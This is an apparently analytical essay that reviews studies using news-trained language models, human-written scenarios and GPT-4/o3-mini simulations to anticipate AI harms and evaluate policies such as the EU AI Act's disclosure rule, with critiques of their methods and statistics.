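- Content safety risks, such as abusive or sexual material, appeared in 8.3%.
- Existential risks appeared in 7.2%.
- Environmental risks appeared in 1.9%.

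The results on cognitive risks partly revise the 2024 finding, because harms close to alienation and loss of agency do appear in the news, at least in later articles and with finer categories than BERTopic's ten. Existential risks also look more common than "very few" suggests, though a share of articles isn't comparable with a share of impacts. Existential risks were more common in outlets on the political right (9.1%) than on the left (6.8%), while environmental risks were more common on the left (2.4% against 0.7%).

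Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), using 36,793 impacts from 12,385 articles. This time GPT-4o sorted the impacts into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. GPT-4o's average F1 score rose to 0.90. The last three columns below show the percentage of each country's articles that mention a risk in each of the three most common categories.

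| Country | Articles | Outlets | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 69 | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 18 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| India | 1,255 | 4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Australia | 561 | 7 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| Israel | 266 | 4 | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |
| South Africa | 206 | 3 | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |

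Coverage of every category except privacy and security varied significantly by country in chi-square tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce differences this large. Risks from how people interact with AI, including loss of agency, received the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles overall.

Differences between the national figures may really be differences between a few newsrooms, since South Africa's figures come from three outlets and India's and Israel's from four each. The tests treat every article as independent, so they can't distinguish between the two. Allaham and colleagues also retrieved only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, and all the articles they read were in English. The variation still matters for the models fine-tuned in 2024, mostly on American and Indian coverage, because the later study found that Indian outlets gave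 less space than American ones to both socioeconomic harms and discrimination.

The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated "right" mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 40.2% for those rated "right-center" and 36.7% for those rated "left". They mentioned malicious use more often than outlets rated "left" did (43.1% against 36.2%), as well as discrimination and toxicity (36.1% against 24.9%). Only about 460 articles came from outlets rated "right", so their percentages are less certain than those for the larger groups.

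The same category could also contain very different complaints. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman arrested after a false facial recognition match. Two models, each fine-tuned on one group of outlets, could both score well for covering discrimination even if developers using them would learn about different victims.

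## From single impacts to scenarios

An impact statement is one sentence about a harm, while a scenario is a story in which the harm comes about. In the prompts for their 2026 simulation of AI policies, Barnett and colleagues define a scenario as a short story with a setting of time and place, characters with motivations and goals, and a plot. Some scenarios are predictions, and others describe how to reach a goal. In *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) consider exploratory scenarios the most suitable for assessing AI's impacts. An exploratory scenario describes one of many ways events could develop from present conditions and is not meant as a prediction.

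### What a scenario adds

One impact that GPT-4 generated for Allaham and Diakopoulos was that AI could undermine democracy by "manipulating voters' choices based on targeted and potentially misleading information". This suggests a mechanism, but a scenario writer would still have to make up most of the story. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

| | In the impact statement | In one possible scenario |
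|---|---|---|
| Actors | AI and voters | A campaign consultant whose candidate is behind in the polls, retired voters, and the only reporter left at the local paper |
| Setting | None | A mayoral race in a mid-sized city in Ohio |
| Time | None | The last ten days before the election of November 2029 |
| Causal sequence | Misleading information changes votes, which harms democracy | The consultant buys data on voters and has a chatbot write thousands of personal messages. Some give the wrong closing time for polling stations. The reporter is too busy to check. Several hundred people arrive late, the candidate wins by fewer votes than that, and the losing side rejects the result. |

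Readers can challenge every step in the last row. The chatbot might refuse, or election officials might spot the false closing time within hours. The steps also show where someone could intervene, for example by restricting the sale of voter data. Another writer could start from the same sentence and blame a news site that publishes AI-written text without checking it. Nobody in that scenario would intend harm, and the remedy would be different.

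Allaham and Diakopoulos's method can help at the start of this work by supplying many harms to write about. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, a 2024 conference paper, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos asked GPT-4, without such a list, for ten scenarios on each of ten broad themes. Nine of the ten scenarios on well-being discussed mental harm, and none discussed physical harm. The researchers got a wider range by prompting separately for each of 50 specific impacts. This suggests that the ten news categories are too broad to serve as prompts, since "societal impacts" alone accounts for nearly half the corpus. The individual impacts from the news, or the output of many runs of a fine-tuned model, would probably work better.

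The categories are more useful for checking finished scenarios, because a team can sort its scenarios into them and see which categories are empty. For example, none of the 119 scenarios that Kieslich and colleagues analysed mentions the environmental harms of AI, while the news corpus includes the carbon emissions of data centres. A team can only find missing harms this way if journalists have written about them.

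The 2024 ratings are weak evidence of whether a model could write the story itself. The researchers rated single sentences, so they never judged whether one event would lead to the next. They also split each article's harms into separate training pairs. If a journalist had described lost jobs leading to worse reporting, that link would usually be missing from the data. And because the ratings measure plausibility rather than probability, a writer with twenty "very plausible" impacts can't tell which is the most likely.

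### The untested question of foresight

The study also doesn't show whether the models can anticipate harms that nobody has reported yet. Allaham and Diakopoulos split their pairs at random, so the training and test articles both come from January 2020 to June 2023. A test article about cloned voices could be older than the training articles on the same subject. The researchers therefore measured how well models reproduce the concerns of a period after training on thousands of examples from it. That is a reasonable test of whether a model has learned what harms look like in the news.

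A dated test would separate the two:

1. Choose a cut-off date and fine-tune the model only on articles from before it. The base model must also predate the cut-off, or it may already have read the later news.
2. Write the functional descriptions from earlier material, such as product announcements. A description based on an article about a harm can give the harm away.
3. Have the model write a fixed number of impacts for each description, say twenty.
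4. Collect the harms in later articles and remove every kind that had appeared before the cut-off.
5. Have people who don't know the source of each impact decide which of the remaining harms the model named.

The main score would be the share of new harms that the model found:

new-harm recall = new kinds of harm the model named ÷ all new kinds of harm in the later articles

Removing the old harms matters because a model could otherwise score well by repeating old news. If the later articles contained 50 kinds of harm and 45 had appeared before, such a model could name 90% of the 50 kinds and still have a new-harm recall of zero. The fixed number of impacts matters too, because a model with unlimited guesses would eventually name almost everything. A panel of people given the same descriptions before the cut-off would provide a useful comparison.

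A predicted impact that matches no news coverage may still be correct, because the harm may not have happened yet or may have gone unreported. The score would therefore measure how well a model predicts news coverage, which is only a proxy for how well it predicts harm.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. Mistral released the 7B model in September 2023, and the researchers' later news collections run to October 2024. Articles from October 2023 onwards would give about a year of coverage that can't have been in the fine-tuned model's training data. But the later collections come from a different search tool and different outlets, so a harm could look new just because the first search had missed it. Someone would have to check each apparently new harm against a wider archive.

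### Proposed uses and a trial on the paper itself

Allaham and Diakopoulos thought the models were already good enough to use. They suggested that scientists could use them to think about the broader effects of their research, and that technology companies could give them to developers early in a project, perhaps as part of an internal audit. With a simple interface, journalists could use them to look for new angles to report on, and policymakers could use them to prepare the risk assessments that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for. They also raised the possibility of deliberately adjusting the training data. If people agreed that environmental harms deserved more attention, a developer could add more examples of them so that the model would name them more often.

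They also warned that users who treat the output as conclusive, or as a complete list of possible negative impacts, may think less critically and anticipate less on their own. They therefore see these tools as supporting human anticipation, not replacing it. They had no plans to share the articles or the fine-tuned models for commercial use, because courts were still considering whether training on scraped news is lawful.

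Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the tool on their own abstract to look for harms they had overlooked, and GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B each wrote five negative impacts. In the January version, they report that one of GPT-4's answers was that relying on existing news could cause "a lack of foresight regarding unforeseen or novel negative impacts". A dated test would measure this same weakness. Another was that the models could amplify the exaggerations of some news coverage. One of Mistral-7B's answers was that lawmaking institutions could lose influence over decisions about AI.

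In May, the researchers repeated the exercise with the revised abstract and got different answers. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that the output might not match what policymakers need, and Mistral-7B wrote that the models might generate impacts "not grounded in reality". The researchers quote four of GPT-4's answers in each version. All four from January mention news media, but none from May do. The January functional description of the paper began with news analysis, while the May description mentioned news only in passing, as training material for the smaller models. Two runs can't prove that the description caused the difference, but anyone using the tool should probably try several descriptions of the same technology.

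### Scenarios written by people

Kieslich and colleagues studied what people outside the usual expert panels expect from generative AI in the news. In August and September 2023, they recruited 156 residents of EU countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A third were news consumers, a third worked in content creation such as journalism or marketing, and a third in information technology. Each wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters about a main character from their own group.

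The researchers removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that looked AI-written. They had disabled pasting, and they removed any story that met at least two of four criteria: a detection program rated it as probably AI-generated, it took under 20 minutes to write, it read like ChatGPT's output, or its writer spent less than two minutes on the instructions. In the remaining 119 stories, they identified the ten themes and 50 specific impacts that Barnett and colleagues later used.

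Unlike single impacts, the stories show how one harm leads to another. In many of them, news organisations under economic pressure publish AI-generated text with little checking. Journalists lose their jobs, the quality of the news falls, misinformation spreads, and in some stories the public becomes so polarised that fights break out. The stories also show why the characters act as they do. Some spread fake news on purpose, some fail to foresee a problem, and others know the risk but use AI anyway because they're afraid of losing their jobs.

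The topics people wrote about depended partly on their role. Harm to well-being was most common in news consumers' stories, and security problems were most common in technology workers' stories. Content creators described the widest range of problems with the quality of journalism. A few stories were about people losing control over AI or becoming disoriented by conflicting sources, which is similar to the loss of agency missing from the 2024 news categories.

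The sample was also narrow in race and education. About 89% of the writers were white and 71% had at least a bachelor's degree. The instructions may also have influenced the stories. Participants read about generative AI's limitations, including inaccuracy and bias, before they began, and nearly every story included concerns about media quality. The instructions also directed attention to the news, which may partly explain the lack of environmental harms.

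Afterwards, the researchers asked whether a legal duty to disclose the use of generative AI would change the story. Forty-three writers expected it to be highly effective, and 23 expected no effect. The doubters argued that readers would ignore the labels, as many smokers ignore warnings on cigarette packs, and that malicious actors wouldn't add them.

### Scenarios before and after a rule

Barnett and colleagues tested the same idea in 2024 by asking GPT-4 to write three scenarios for each of the 50 impacts, set in the United States in 2029. GPT-4 then rewrote each one as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the disclosure rule, were in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended harm, and dropped 11 of the 50 impacts. For example, GPT-4 didn't produce usable stories about discrimination, possibly because of its safety training, and wrote about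 anxiety when the prompt asked for physical harm. Current models may do better than this one, which dates from early 2024.

That left 117 pairs of stories. The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States, who each rated three pairs, so every pair had six raters. On five-point scales, the original stories averaged 3.94 for plausibility and 3.66 for severity. The rule lowered severity by 0.38 points and magnitude (how many people the harm could affect) by 0.23. The table shows the change in severity by theme, with the number of pairs calculated from the impacts that passed the check.

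| Theme | Pairs of stories | Change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | 3 | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | 6 | −0.72 |
| Labour | 15 | −0.63 |
| Political | 12 | −0.56 |
| Well-being | 6 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | 15 | −0.36 |
| Media quality | 36 | −0.34 |
| Social cohesion | 12 | Not significant |
| Education | 6 | Not significant |
| Security | 6 | Not significant |

The largest effect has the weakest support, since it comes from three pairs of stories about copyright and 18 ratings. A more basic problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories the raters judged, and so decided how well the rule worked. In one original story, an AI news generator invents a scandal that forces a candidate out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article has an "AI-generated" label and readers all pay attention to the fact-check. Many of the human writers had doubted that readers would do this. The ratings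 measure how people respond to a story in which labels work, so they can't show whether labels would work.

Some of the drop in severity may also come from the rewriting itself. The researchers could have checked this by having GPT-4 rewrite the stories under an irrelevant law, but they did not. They present the method as an inexpensive way to decide which policies deserve proper trials.

### Simulating many policies at once

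In 2026, Barnett and colleagues extended the method from one rule to combinations of rules. They used three stories written by GPT-4 for each of three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Members of the public had already proposed measures against these harms, such as labelling AI-generated articles or teaching digital literacy in schools. The 31 measures against political manipulation give 2³¹ possible combinations, or just over two billion.

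The researchers searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It starts with random sets of measures, scores them, mixes the better ones, makes small random changes, and repeats until it stops finding improvements. For every set, o3-mini rewrote the stories as if the measures were law and then rated the results. The score for a set of measures was

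F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in the severity and magnitude of the harm, C is the cost of the measures according to experts, and D is how much members of the public want them. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts. With only harm reduction counted, the best sets contained 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points. With equal weights, the algorithm usually chose a single measure, and severity fell by 1.28.

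The researchers themselves served as the experts, and their judgement clearly affected the results. They considered some measures legally or technically impossible, such as a government ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Without cost as a factor, 67% of the algorithm's solutions included at least one impossible measure.

The researchers had 109 people rate 18 stories to test whether o3-mini could replace human raters. Their ratings correlated with o3-mini's at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. These results are encouraging, but the algorithm has to detect small differences between thousands of versions of the same few stories, which is harder than telling 18 stories apart. People also disagreed with each other a lot. In the larger set of ratings from 2024, their agreement averaged only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect.

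The reductions in severity are probably too large. People had rated the effect of the disclosure rule on political harms at 0.56 points, less than half of o3-mini's figure for a single measure, although the measures and stories were not the same. The algorithm also keeps the sets of measures that score best, and some of them will score well because a rewrite happened to be unusually mild. The researchers point out that a general bias towards large reductions wouldn't change the ranking of policies, but chance differences between rewrites would. Each run cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days. No policymakers have tried the method yet.

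### What people and models each contribute

People were best at explaining why a harm happens. Their stories included moral dilemmas, pressure at work and chains of consequences, and their different jobs led them to write about different problems. The 156 stories were also fairly cheap, at £11 each, or about £1,700 in total before bonuses and fees. Prompted models such as GPT-4 and o3-mini are useful for rewriting the same story a thousand times with one law changed, which a person can't easily do. The models need a detailed list of harms to start from, and someone has to check the causal steps they generate.

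The news-trained models of 2024 could supply part of that list, including some kinds of harm that GPT-4 left out, but they didn't write stories. Both studies by Barnett and colleagues took their harms from stories by the 119 human writers, so they don't show whether starting from the news would lead to better scenarios.
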